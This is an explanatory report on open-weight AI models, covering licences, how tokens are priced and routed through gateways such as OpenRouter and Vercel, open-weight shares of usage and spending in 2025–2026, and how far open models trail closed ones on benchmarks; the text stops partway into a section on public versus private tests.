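# Open-weight models in the AI token economy and whether they will last

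## Open weights, closed models and how tokens are sold

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a large language model has billions or trillions of them. Together with the model's design, they determine what it produces from a given text. Well-known examples of open-weight models are Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and the models of the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu. Closed models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, stay on computers that their developers run or authorise, and customers send them text over the internet. Inference means running a trained model. Companies that sell it usually charge by the token, a piece of text that is often part of a word.

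The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, counts a complete model as weights, architecture and the code for running them. These are easy to copy, but the hardware to run a large model is harder to get. Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly all of them weights. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard* notes that Moonshot trained it to run in a compressed four-bit format. Even so, the parameters take up about 1.4 terabytes, which must fit in the memory of specialised chips, so almost nobody will run K3 at home. Much smaller models can run on ordinary devices. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease with a model small enough to run on a phone with no signal.

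### What a copy of the weights allows

Customers of a closed model can send it text and read its answers. Some developers also sell fine-tuning, which is further training that changes what a finished model does, but the fine-tuned model normally stays on the developer's servers. The developer can raise the price, turn a customer away or retire the model.

Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model privately, so a hospital, for example, can use it without its records leaving its own machines. They can also fine-tune the model and keep or publish the result. The European Open Source AI Index, a Dutch-funded catalogue of models, lists Meta's Llama 3.3 as the base of Nvidia's Llama Nemotron, and DeepSeek V3 as the base of Cogito, a model from another company.

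Other companies can also sell access to an open-weight model, and Kimi K3 shows why a developer might want them to. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled the model because demand had exceeded its computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, which let other companies run K3 on their own chips. By late 2026, twenty of them were selling it through a single marketplace.

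No one can recall a copy of the weights. If Moonshot closed, companies already serving K3 could continue for as long as customers paid for it. Licences restrict some of this on paper, mainly by requiring large sellers to sign a separate agreement, but Lambert (2026) points out in *Open Language Models* that much of this language has never been tested in court.

### Why open-weight is not the same as open-source

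Companies and journalists often use "open-source" and "open-weight" interchangeably. Moonshot, for example, called K3 the first open-source model of its size (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). K3 is open-weight but not open-source, because its licence puts conditions on large commercial users.

The Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI, version 1.0, requires four freedoms: to use a system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it. To make these freedoms usable, a developer must release the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information", which is enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent system". This includes where the data came from, how the developer selected and filtered it, and where others can get any of it that is obtainable.

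The developer does not have to release all the data itself. Some open-source advocates consider that a betrayal because, they argue, nobody can reproduce the system or check its security without the full data. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* replies that a stricter rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche, since a hospital, for instance, cannot legally share patient records. Even the looser rule is demanding. When volunteers tested the definition, an early OLMo model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and EleutherAI's Pythia passed, but Llama 2, Grok and Mixtral did not.

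Mozilla's 2026 survey suggests that little of the market would pass. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe that the Initiative's AI definition requires. However, the ten criteria printed beside this finding come from the Initiative's older definition, which was written for software and has no clause on training data. The finding also covers only the sixteen releases that Mozilla picked. Fully open models do exist, and in the survey's introduction Mozilla praises a Swiss national model released with its weights, data and training code.

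*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) places model releases on a scale with six positions: fully closed, staged release, hosted access through an interface such as a chat page, access through a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. The last two differ in whether the developer holds back components such as the training data. A model's position can change. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, and it now counts as downloadable. The scale doesn't account for licences, so two downloadable models can have the same position even if one is free for any use and the other requires big sellers to negotiate.

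Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B has 32 billion parameters and a permissive licence, Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use, modify and sell it. Ai2's Olmo 3 comes in the same size, and for a company that wants to run a chatbot, the two are equally open. They differ in how much their developers disclosed about how they were made. Alibaba did not publish even the base model from which it made Qwen 3 32B. Ai2 released Olmo 3's code, logs, intermediate versions saved during training, and training data, which includes a pool of 9 trillion tokens of cleaned text for the first stage (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, *Olmo 3*, 2025).

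A researcher can trace Olmo's reasoning back to documents in its training data and check whether a test question was among them. Nobody outside Alibaba can do this reliably for Qwen, which is a practical problem. Ettinger and colleagues cite experiments in which rewarding a model for arbitrary answers improved its scores as much as rewarding it for correct ones, apparently because the test was already in its training data. An outsider could also repeat Olmo's training run. The main 32B model took about 56 days on 1,024 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour, not counting the research that led up to it.

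This openness has not obviously hurt Olmo's performance. A later version, Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, scored 78.1 on the AIME 2025 mathematics test against 70.9 for Qwen 3 32B, though Qwen led by 67.3 to 57.5 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. But both models are small by the standards of late 2026, and nobody has published a data recipe for a model near the size of K3.

Whether a developer releases only the weights or also the training recipe makes little difference to selling tokens, because a seller needs only the weights and a suitable licence. It matters more if the developer stops releasing new models. People who have only the weights can keep using and adapting the old model, but they don't have the recipe to train the next one.

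### The path of a request

Suppose a programmer uses a coding assistant that runs on Kimi K3. The assistant, which is the application, combines the programmer's question, the conversation so far and some relevant files into one long prompt. It sends the prompt to a gateway, a service that offers many models through one connection and charges for them on one bill. OpenRouter is one of the largest gateways.

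OpenRouter passes each request for K3 to a host, a separate company that runs the model and sells access to it, whether or not it trained the model. Only the developer and the cloud companies it has authorised can host a closed model, but OpenRouter can choose among hosts for K3. OpenRouter's *Provider Routing* describes how the gateway chooses. The gateway compares the actual cost of an answer at each host, the host's speed, how often it fails or rejects requests, and whether its output is well formed when the model calls other software. It then picks a host at random, weighted so that those close to the best receive most of the traffic. If the request fails, the gateway sends it to another host.

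The host runs the prompt through the model, sends back the text and reports how many tokens it processed. OpenRouter multiplies the counts by the host's prices and deducts the total from the customer's prepaid credit.

Hosts set separate prices for input, output and cached tokens. Input tokens are the text that the application sends. Output tokens are the text that the model generates, including any reasoning before the answer. Cached tokens are input that matches the start of a recent prompt. The host has kept the intermediate results from processing that text, so it can skip most of the work and charge less. Caching matters a great deal for coding assistants, which resend the whole conversation at every step. OpenRouter therefore keeps sending a conversation to the same host while that host still has the earlier text in its cache.

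The table shows what a hypothetical request to K3 would cost at Moonshot's own prices and at those of a cheaper host on OpenRouter's *MoonshotAI* page for the model. The request has 100,000 input tokens, 90% of them cached, and 2,000 output tokens.

| Type of token | Number | Moonshot, per million | Cost | Cheaper host, per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input, not cached | 10,000 | $3.00 | $0.030 | $0.276 | $0.003 |
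| Input, cached | 90,000 | $0.30 | $0.027 | $0.13 | $0.012 |
| Output | 2,000 | $15.00 | $0.030 | $9.60 | $0.019 |
| Total | 102,000 | | $0.087 | | $0.034 |

The same request would cost 33 cents at Moonshot's prices without the cache. When nine-tenths of the input is cached, cached tokens make up 88% of all tokens in the request but 31% of the bill. That assumption about caching is reasonable, since most K3 hosts on OpenRouter find more than 80% of their input in the cache. Token counts are therefore a poor guide to spending, even within a single model.

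The programmer pays the maker of the assistant, usually by subscription, and that company buys the tokens. OpenRouter adds nothing to the host's price but charges a 5.5% fee when a customer buys credit, which is about half a cent on the more expensive version of this request. The host receives the 8.7 or 3.4 cents and pays for its chips and electricity out of that. Moonshot gets the money if it is the host. If another company hosts the model, Moonshot gets a share only where its licence or a contract provides for one. The developer of a closed model doesn't run the risk of others selling its model without paying it, because nobody can sell the model without its agreement.

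Real chains can be longer. In its catalogue for business customers, Microsoft offers *FW Kimi K3*, a version that the host Fireworks AI runs, and warns buyers that their data will leave Microsoft's systems. Hosts also don't all sell quite the same model under the same name. Some compress a model further to save memory, which can make its answers worse, so OpenRouter lets customers filter hosts by numerical precision.

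### From LLaMA to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Developers were publishing model weights before chatbots became a business. RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* traces the practice to AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition model, and notes that OpenAI released the weights of GPT-1 in 2018. OpenAI at first withheld GPT-2, citing risks such as spam, and then kept GPT-3 closed in 2020 as the commercial value of such models became clear. The current line of large open-weight models began with Meta.

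| Date | Model | Developer | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | LLaMA | Meta | First in Lambert's chronology of key open-weight models |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 | Meta | Its largest version has 405 billion parameters |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | A reasoning model under the permissive MIT licence; Nvidia lost over half a trillion dollars in market value that month |
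| August 2025 | gpt-oss | OpenAI | OpenAI's return to publishing the weights of a language model |
| November 2025 | Olmo 3 | Ai2 | Training data and code as well as weights |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 2.8 trillion parameters, with a more restrictive licence than its predecessor |
| August 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Zhipu | A rival to K3 a month later |
| November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | The current leader |

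The lead in open-weight models passed from an American company to Chinese ones in about two years. RedMonk found that the largest and best open-weight models of 2026 came from China, with a few exceptions such as Nvidia's Nemotron.

Developers now tend to sell access to a model before they publish its weights. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, tried K3.1 Pro through Moonshot's paid service on 23 October, when the company was promising the weights by 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported their release on 5 November. For about twelve days, customers could use K3.1 Pro only as they would a closed model. RedMonk puts the usual wait at 10 to 14 days for Chinese developers and often a hundred or more for American ones, if they release the weights at all. This head start has some commercial value because the model can compete with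 closed ones. Willison noted that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had scored K3.1 Pro at 55, ahead of every closed model he listed except Claude Opus 5.5, at 58.

### Three senses of "durable"

People who ask whether open-weight models will last may be asking any of three questions, which can have different answers: whether models already published will stay in use, whether companies will keep publishing strong new ones, or whether open models will keep a share of what customers spend on AI.

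Llama is the clearest case. Meta never released the weights of Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, and in the spring of 2026 it launched Llama's successor, Muse Spark, as a closed model "not suitable for open sourcing". Meta had thus stopped supplying strong new open models, but Llama remained in use. UC Today put its downloads from the model library Hugging Face at 476 million in February 2026, second only to Qwen. Downloads don't prove that people run a model, but OpenRouter's guide to routing still uses Llama 3.3, from 2024, as an example of a model that customers call.

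Meta later returned to publishing open weights, and by October Lambert was listing its Muse Spark Open. The model's licence requires inference businesses above a $20 million threshold to sign a separate agreement with Meta.

Share of spending can likewise differ from share of use. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites an estimate from Mozilla's first edition that open models accounted for 20% of tokens and 4% of revenue. Staying in use is the easiest of the three, since a downloaded file does not expire and a host needs only enough customers to keep some chips busy. Training a successor to K3 requires a company willing to pay for the training and then give the weights away.

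## How much of token use and spending goes to open models

Nobody counts all the tokens that the world's AI models process. The best public evidence comes from gateways, which pass requests to many competing models and can total the usage across them. On two large public gateways, OpenRouter and Vercel, open-weight models account for most of the tokens but a minority of the spending. On the gateway Databricks runs for its business customers, they process a little under a third of the tokens.

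### Shares on three gateways

OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026) covers 3.13 quadrillion tokens and 209 billion requests from December 2025 to November 2026. Vercel, which hosts web applications, publishes a monthly index of the traffic through its own gateway. The edition that runs to April, *AI Gateway production index* (2026), covers seven months of data from more than 200,000 teams. Databricks, which sells software for storing and analysing company data, bases its AI Index on anonymised records from more than 10,000 organisations, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA en entreprise* (2026).

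The Vercel figures in the table come from several editions of its index. The April and June figures are from *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (Vercel, 2026), and the July figures are from *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (Vercel, 2026). The August shares are from *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026). On 19 October, heise online (2026) reported that open-weight models had passed 70% of Vercel's tokens for the first time.

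| Gateway | Period | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter | Week of 1 December 2025 | 31% | – |
| OpenRouter | Week of 23 November 2026 | 78% | a little over 25% |
| Vercel | April 2026 | 11% | under 4% |
| Vercel | June 2026 | 29% | under 4% |
| Vercel | July 2026 | 36% | 8.6% |
| Vercel | August 2026 | 56% | 14% |
| Vercel | October 2026 report | over 70% | – |
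| Databricks | July 2026 | 7.3% | – |
| Databricks | Early November 2026 | 30.9% | – |

Vercel's method makes its shares for April to July too low. Vercel counted a token as open-weight only if one of four developers (DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot or Z.ai, which is Zhipu's international name) served its own model. It did not count requests to Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma or OpenAI's gpt-oss, or to Moonshot's Kimi models when another company served them. Vercel also revises its figures for past months. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) gives the April share as 13%, but the difference matters little to a rise of this size.

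The open-weight share on Databricks more than quadrupled between July and September. Le Monde Informatique cites an analysis by the investor Tomasz Tunguz, who found that the share reached about 33% in September and then settled at about 31%, during a period when OpenAI cut its prices sharply. On OpenRouter, the open-weight share was still climbing in late November. Databricks says its figure covers only models it hosts itself and excludes requests that customers send through its gateway to outside providers. If customers mostly use those outside connections for Claude and GPT, the open-weight share of everything they send is below 31%.

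Open-weight models gained share on OpenRouter while the use of closed models also grew. The gateway processed 5.4 trillion tokens in the first week of December 2025 and 250 trillion in the last full week of November 2026. Multiplying these totals by the shares in the table shows that open-weight use rose 116-fold, from about 1.7 trillion tokens to 195 trillion, while closed use rose fifteenfold, from about 3.7 trillion to 55 trillion. On Vercel, closed models' share of spending fell by about five percentage points in July, but total spending rose by 37%, so customers still spent about 30% more on closed models than in June.

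OpenRouter's figures also allow a rough estimate of weekly spending in dollars. In the week of 9 November the gateway processed 182 trillion tokens. Agents, which are programs that call a model repeatedly to complete a task, sent about 79% of them at an average price of 12 cents per million, or about $17 million in total. Agents accounted for 54% of spending that month, so total spending was around $32 million a week. A quarter of that, about $8 million, would have been split among all the hosts and developers of open-weight models on OpenRouter.

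### What an average token costs

In Vercel's August figures, open-weight models accounted for 56% of tokens and 14% of spending, and closed models accounted for the rest. Dividing each group's share of spending by its share of tokens gives 0.25 for open-weight models and 1.95 for closed ones, so an average open-weight token cost about an eighth as much as an average closed one. Vaughan-Nichols did the same calculation and got the same answer.

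More generally, if open-weight models have a share *t* of tokens and a share *s* of spending, the ratio of the closed price to the open price is

(1 − *s*)/(1 − *t*) ÷ *s*/*t*.

The formula gives a ratio of about 10 for Vercel in June, 6 in July and 7.8 in August. OpenRouter's November shares give a ratio between roughly 8 and 10, depending on which week's token share is used.

These ratios compare averages, and a customer who replaces a particular closed model with a particular open one may save much more or much less, because prices vary widely within each group. In July, according to Vercel, Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM 5.2 drew significant volume at more than eleven times DeepSeek's price per token. OpenAI's cheapest model, GPT-5-Nano, cost a sixth of the gateway's average price per token, while the average open-weight token cost nearly a quarter of that price. A customer who cared only about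 price could therefore pay less than the open-weight average without leaving OpenAI.

Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2 are also why the ratio fell between June and July. From April to June, DeepSeek's models took a large part of Vercel's traffic, but the open-weight share of spending stayed below 4%. In July that share more than doubled, and Moonshot and Zhipu accounted for over 90% of the increase. DeepSeek processed a quarter of all tokens that month, but its share of spending barely changed. Sales of these two expensive models are better evidence than DeepSeek's much larger volume for whether open-weight models can keep a share of spending.

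The average price of a token on Vercel fell by 23.2% in August, according to Kitson. Given the shares for July and August, this implies that the average open-weight token became about 20% cheaper and the average closed token about 5% more expensive. If customers had kept July's mix of open and closed models, the overall average would have risen slightly. The whole fall therefore came from customers sending a larger share of their traffic to open-weight models, which are cheap partly because several hosts compete to run each one.

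Vercel and Databricks both estimate spending by multiplying tokens by published list prices, not from invoices. This lets Vercel include teams that use its gateway with their own accounts at a model developer. But it overstates spending by large customers with negotiated discounts and by customers who run an open-weight model at a host that charges less than the developer. These errors affect both open and closed models, and nobody outside the companies can tell which they affect more.

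### Why agents raise the token count

A chatbot user sends a short prompt and reads the answer before sending another. An agent might read a file, change a line, run a test, look at the error and try again, and at every step it resends the whole conversation to the model.

A hypothetical agent starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and files, and each step adds 1,200 tokens of results. By the 112th call, the prompt has grown to about 153,000 tokens, but the model has processed 9.7 million tokens in total because it has processed most of the material dozens of times. The total grows with the square of the number of steps, so a job with twice as many steps can use almost four times as many tokens.

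Real agents on OpenRouter are close to this example. OpenRouter reports that in October their average request had 86,200 tokens and their average conversation had 112 turns, compared with about 3,500 tokens and 6 turns for humans. Multiplying the averages gives about 9.7 million tokens for an agent's conversation and 21,000 for a person's, or roughly 460 times as many for the agent. The agent has probably done more work, but few people would say it completed 460 times as many tasks.

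OpenRouter identifies agents by their behaviour. It scores each API key, the code that identifies a customer's application, from 0 to 1 based on seven signals, including how often the application uses tools and how quickly one request follows another. Keys that score at least 0.5 count as agents, those below 0.25 count as humans, and the rest are mixed. In October, agents used a tool in 80% of their requests and humans in 1%. A person may still be closely supervising an application that counts as an agent.

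Agents sent 19% of OpenRouter's tokens in December 2025 and overtook humans in the week of 2 February. By November they were sending 79% of tokens but making only 21% of requests. Vercel recorded the same trend earlier. Requests that ended with the model calling a tool rose from 11.4% of all requests and 31.6% of tokens in October 2025 to 22.2% of requests and 58.9% of tokens by April 2026, when they were on average about five times as long as other requests. Vercel's figure of 2.6 times is smaller because it compares them with the average of all requests.

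OpenRouter attributes the growth of open-weight use to agents. In January and February, only a few developers had models that could do agent work well, but open-weight models became good enough later in the year. Price then mattered more than it had for chat. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) points out that a company may accept one expensive call to answer a question, but has much more reason to save money when an agent makes 20 or 50 calls to finish a job.

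The prices of agents' tokens fit this explanation. In early January, tokens used by agents on OpenRouter cost an average of $1.00 per million, and those used by humans cost $0.82. By the week of 9 November, the averages were $0.12 for agents and $0.41 for humans. Cheaper open-weight models probably account for part of the fall, but caching does too. Input made up 99% of agents' tokens in October. Much of it was text that the model had already processed, and an uncached input token cost customers nearly eight times as much as a cached one. The published averages don't separate the two effects.

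Agents also still use closed models. Coding is the largest use of Vercel's gateway, and in July DeepSeek processed nearly a third of the coding tokens there, while Anthropic collected more than 80% of the money.

A high token share can therefore exaggerate how much of the world's AI work open-weight models do. If two models each complete 100 programming jobs, but one takes twice as many steps because it makes more mistakes, the less capable model will have the higher token share. A newer model can also use far more tokens than the one it replaces. On Vercel, requests to Kimi K3 were about twelve times as long as requests to K2.5, because customers gave K3 longer jobs. Counting completed tasks would avoid these problems, but a gateway records only requests, not whether a job succeeded.

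### What gateway data leave out

Gateway data doesn't include conversations by ChatGPT or Claude subscribers, which go directly to the developer's own servers. It also doesn't include tokens that companies buy directly from a developer or through a contract with a cloud company such as Microsoft. Most of the best-known paid chatbots run on closed models, so including subscriptions would probably lower the open-weight share of spending.

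Gateway figures also leave out much open-weight use, because many customers buy directly from hosts. Two of these hosts, Fireworks AI and Together AI, reported more than 40 trillion tokens a day and more than 400 trillion a month respectively, according to Constellation Research in August. Fireworks' figure comes to more than 280 trillion a week, more than OpenRouter processed in its busiest reported week three months later. More than 95% of Fireworks' traffic goes to models that customers have specialised on their own data, which rarely appear on a public marketplace.

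Michigan Public's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026) notes that some users also run models on their own machines. They pay for chips and electricity instead of tokens, so their use would not appear in any share of token spending even if someone could count the tokens.

The open-weight share of all tokens, including this traffic, is hard to estimate. Tunguz wrote in an analysis of OpenRouter's rankings that open models were still "a fraction of overall inference".

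Gateway customers are also unusually willing to switch models and attentive to price. A company that uses only Claude can avoid OpenRouter's 5.5% fee by buying from Anthropic, but a company that wants to compare ten models has good reason to pay it. Companies on Databricks' gateway already keep their data with Databricks, which may be why the open-weight share there is less than half of OpenRouter's.

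A few heavy users can move the totals. The startup Lindy switched all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter*. In June, open-weight models had 29% of Vercel's tokens, but only about one in eight of its enterprise customers was running such a model in production. The customer share was lower even though it used a broader definition, which includes models like Qwen and gpt-oss at any host.

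Free offers can also inflate token shares. Developers and hosts sometimes let customers use a new model free for a few weeks, which attracts traffic that might disappear once customers have to pay. Free offers cannot explain most of the open-weight lead on OpenRouter, however. Even if a quarter of the tokens in late November had been free, and all of those had gone to open-weight models, these models would still have processed 71% of the paid tokens.

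Token shares can also reverse within months. Google's models processed nearly 40% of Vercel's tokens in April and 11% in July. Google lost most of this share in consumer applications such as personal assistants, where DeepSeek gained. *Teams are moving to new models* (Cawley, 2026) reported in November that AI models on Vercel had a half-life of only six weeks. The rise of open-weight models as a group has lasted longer than this, but customers who moved to DeepSeek for its price could leave just as quickly if a closed model became cheaper.

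All three companies benefit when customers use many models. OpenRouter and Vercel sell access to a range of models, and Databricks hosts and promotes open-weight models. That is no reason to think their numbers are false, but outsiders cannot check them against the underlying records.

### Surveys of what companies spend

Surveys seem to contradict the gateway data. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures found that Anthropic received 40% of companies' spending on models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%, according to a summary by the blogger kcalhoon. The remaining 12% went to all other developers, whether their models were open or closed.

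Menlo published these figures in December 2025, when open-weight models processed less than 10% of Vercel's tokens and about a third of OpenRouter's. It surveyed US companies, many of which buy directly from developers and never use a public gateway. Menlo has also invested in Anthropic, which came first in its figures.

Menlo's survey and the gateway data largely agree on spending. The four largest closed developers received at least 93% of spending on Vercel in every month from December 2025 to June 2026, a larger share than Menlo found for its top three. The figures seem to conflict when people compare Menlo's share of spending with a gateway's share of tokens. The survey's main weakness is its age. It predates Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, and the open-weight share of spending on Vercel more than tripled between June and August. The survey cannot show whether companies that buy outside the gateways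 have also shifted spending toward open-weight models since then.

### How much of the use is Chinese-built

Chinese companies developed most of the open-weight models that gateway customers use. By August 2026 Chinese models had more than 60% of OpenRouter's traffic, according to Fortune (2026), and the share of American models had fallen from about 70% to about 30% in a year. The five most-used models in July were all Chinese. Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 was first, followed by models from DeepSeek, MiniMax, Alibaba and Moonshot.

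This change took less than two years. OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz studied 100 trillion tokens of the gateway's traffic and found that the share going to Chinese open-weight models was 1.2% in late 2024 and reached nearly 30% during 2025. ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage* presented this as a share of worldwide use, a common mistake with gateway data.

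US companies have also shifted toward Chinese models. CNBC reported in July that these models had processed more than 30% of the tokens US companies used through OpenRouter in every week since 8 February, with a peak of 46%. The average was 11% over the previous twelve months and 4.5% in the first half of 2025. Some later accounts, including The Decoder's, described these figures as shares of all OpenRouter traffic, but Human Progress' *Chinese AI models are gaining ground with US companies* quotes CNBC's wording, which specifies US companies only. By mid-July their share had reached a record 58%, according to Fortune, almost as high as the share among all OpenRouter customers.

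"Chinese-built" and "open-weight" are different categories, although their shares are close. Databricks' open-weight count includes the American models Llama, Gemma and gpt-oss. Vercel's count for April to July covers only four developers, all Chinese, so its open-weight share for those months is the share of those four companies.

Many American startups use Chinese-built models through paid hosts in the United States to keep their users' data in the country, Michigan Public reported. OpenRouter would count tokens from these models as Chinese in its traffic figures even when an American host ran the model and received the customer's payment.

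## How far open models trail closed ones

The best open-weight models of 2026 have scored about as well on general tests as the best closed models did two to six months earlier. Published estimates of this lag range from a few weeks to eight months, because analysts use different tests, dates and rules for deciding when one model has matched another.

### How to calculate the lag

Capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it. For an open-weight model with a score of *s*, let T(*s*) be the first day on which a publicly available closed model scored *s* or higher on the same test. Then

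lag at release = day the weights came out − T(*s*)

lag today = today's date − T(*s*).

For open-weight models as a group, *s* is the best score any of them has achieved so far. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated the group's lag on 3 December using Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale.

1. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337.
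2. The first public closed model to score at least 337 was Claude Fable 5.1, on 1 September.
3. From 1 September to 3 December is 93 days, or about three months.

Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, so the lag at release was 64 days. Neither model changed during the next 29 days, but the lag grew to 93 days, and it will keep growing by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out in July and 194 days behind by 3 November.

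The leading closed model on 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, 31 points more than K3.1 Pro. That lead isn't used to calculate the backward-looking gap, which requires only past scores, and it doesn't show when an open-weight model will reach 368. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) calls the time until then the forward-looking gap, and estimating it requires a forecast.

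Closed models' scores rise in jumps, so a small difference in score can make a large difference in lag. Amazon's open-weight model Ergo scored 323, only 14 points below K3.1 Pro. But it was 175 days behind closed models when it was released on 1 December, because Claude Fable 5 had reached that level in June.

An open-weight model also usually scores somewhere between two closed ones. Raschka measures the lag from the closed model just above it. *Podcast #21* (Lambert, 2026) describes measuring from the last closed model it surpassed, which gives a longer lag. When Moonshot announced K3, its score on Artificial Analysis' main index was between those of Fable 5, which was 37 days old, and Claude Opus 4.8, which was 49 days old.

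The result also depends on which models count as public. K3.1 Pro's lag would have been 52 days if Raschka had counted from 23 October, when Moonshot began selling access. In late October, K3.1 Pro was 12 points behind the closed leader on the main index, but the best models whose weights people could already download were 26 points behind.

### Why the estimates differ

The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026. It used its own Capabilities Index, or ECI, which combines many benchmarks. Both the ECI and the Progress Index rely on item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates how able each test-taker is and how hard each question is. In the simplest version, a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

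P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

On the ECI, a model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. The ECI also estimates how sharply each benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains that a common scale is useful because most benchmarks become too easy within months or years, so old and new models have often been tested on different ones.

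For each day of the period, Epoch took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. It resampled the benchmark scores many times and counted the open-weight model as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. This test is lenient, and when Epoch instead required the open-weight model's best estimate to be higher, the average lag rose to six months.

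The stricter rule is almost the same as Raschka's, so six months is the fairer figure to compare with his 93 days. Epoch's average also includes the weeks between strong open-weight releases, whereas Raschka measured the gap a month after one.

Mozilla arrived at 4.4 months by a different route. It used data from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task a model can complete half the time, where length means the time a skilled person would need. Mozilla estimated that closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open-weight models could, and that the length for closed models doubled every 5.5 months. The lag is the time that closed models take to improve by a factor of 1.74:

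5.5 × log₂(1.74) ≈ 4.4 months.

This depends heavily on the doubling time. With scaling01's figure of about four months, the same ratio gives a lag of 3.2 months.

The lag in cybersecurity is longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October the best open-weight model on cybersecurity tasks, GLM-5.3, matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier. In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, estimated the lag at four to seven months. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it. On simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself, GLM-5.2 got only about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

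AISI had measured lags of six to ten months through most of 2025, so open-weight models had gained ground. But it warned that this did not predict whether they would match the large jumps that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 was still significantly below the latest closed models. Defenders watch this lag closely because it is roughly how long they have before similar abilities become available without a developer's monitoring.

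Estimates for K3 alone range from no lag to about six months. It beat Fable 5 on benchmarks that the research firm SemiAnalysis chose. It was 37 to 49 days behind on Artificial Analysis' main index and 95 days behind on the Progress Index. scaling01 used a preliminary ECI score to put it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind, and the blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed six months. The shortest figures come from indexes that give a lot of weight to coding and agent work, which Moonshot had concentrated on.

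### Tasks where open models keep up

The table compares some of the strongest open-weight models with closed ones. The web-page, knowledge-work and retrieval results come from Mozilla, the Terminal-Bench 4.0 scores from Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, and the other two rows from Amazon (2026).

| Task | Open-weight result | Closed result | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building web pages (Frontend Code Arena) | Kimi K3: first, at 1679 Elo | All lower | September 2026 |
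| Software engineering (DeepSWE) | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 77.9 | Claude Opus 5.5: 71.3 | December 2026 |
| Work in a computer terminal (Terminal-Bench 4.0) | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 65.7 | Claude Opus 5.5: 66.4 | October 2026 |
| Expert knowledge work (GDPval-AA v2) | Kimi K3: 92 Elo behind | Claude Fable 5 | September 2026 |
| Finding several facts in a million tokens | DeepSeek V4 Pro: 41% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 89% | September 2026 |
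| Scientific research (Terminal-Bench Science) | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 35.7 | GPT-6 Astra: 67.9 | December 2026 |

Elo ratings come from head-to-head comparisons. On the usual scale, a 92-point lead means judges would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time. The retrieval result predates K3.1 Pro, which also accepts a million tokens. But a model that accepts a long input may still fail to find information in it. Open-weight models also trail in visual reasoning. In September, they were about seven months behind on Epoch's test of understanding photographs of furniture assembly.

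Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, offers an explanation for this pattern. Programmers have published huge amounts of code, and a computer can check whether a program works. Accounting, law and healthcare depend more on private data and specialised software. The leading US labs pay very high prices for training environments, which are sets of practice tasks with automatic grading. Their followers, often in China, buy these environments later at a steep discount. Lambert therefore expects open-weight models to keep up on tests that a training environment can imitate, and to struggle more with specialised knowledge work.

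In ordinary use, he also noticed that agents running on open-weight models needed restarting more often during long jobs. Benchmarks made of short tasks would miss this.

### Public and private tests

Developers can train a model on practice tasks that resemble a public benchmark, which raises its score more than its usefulness. This is harder when the questions are secret, so comparing a model's scores on public and private tests gives some idea of how much this training inflates public scores.

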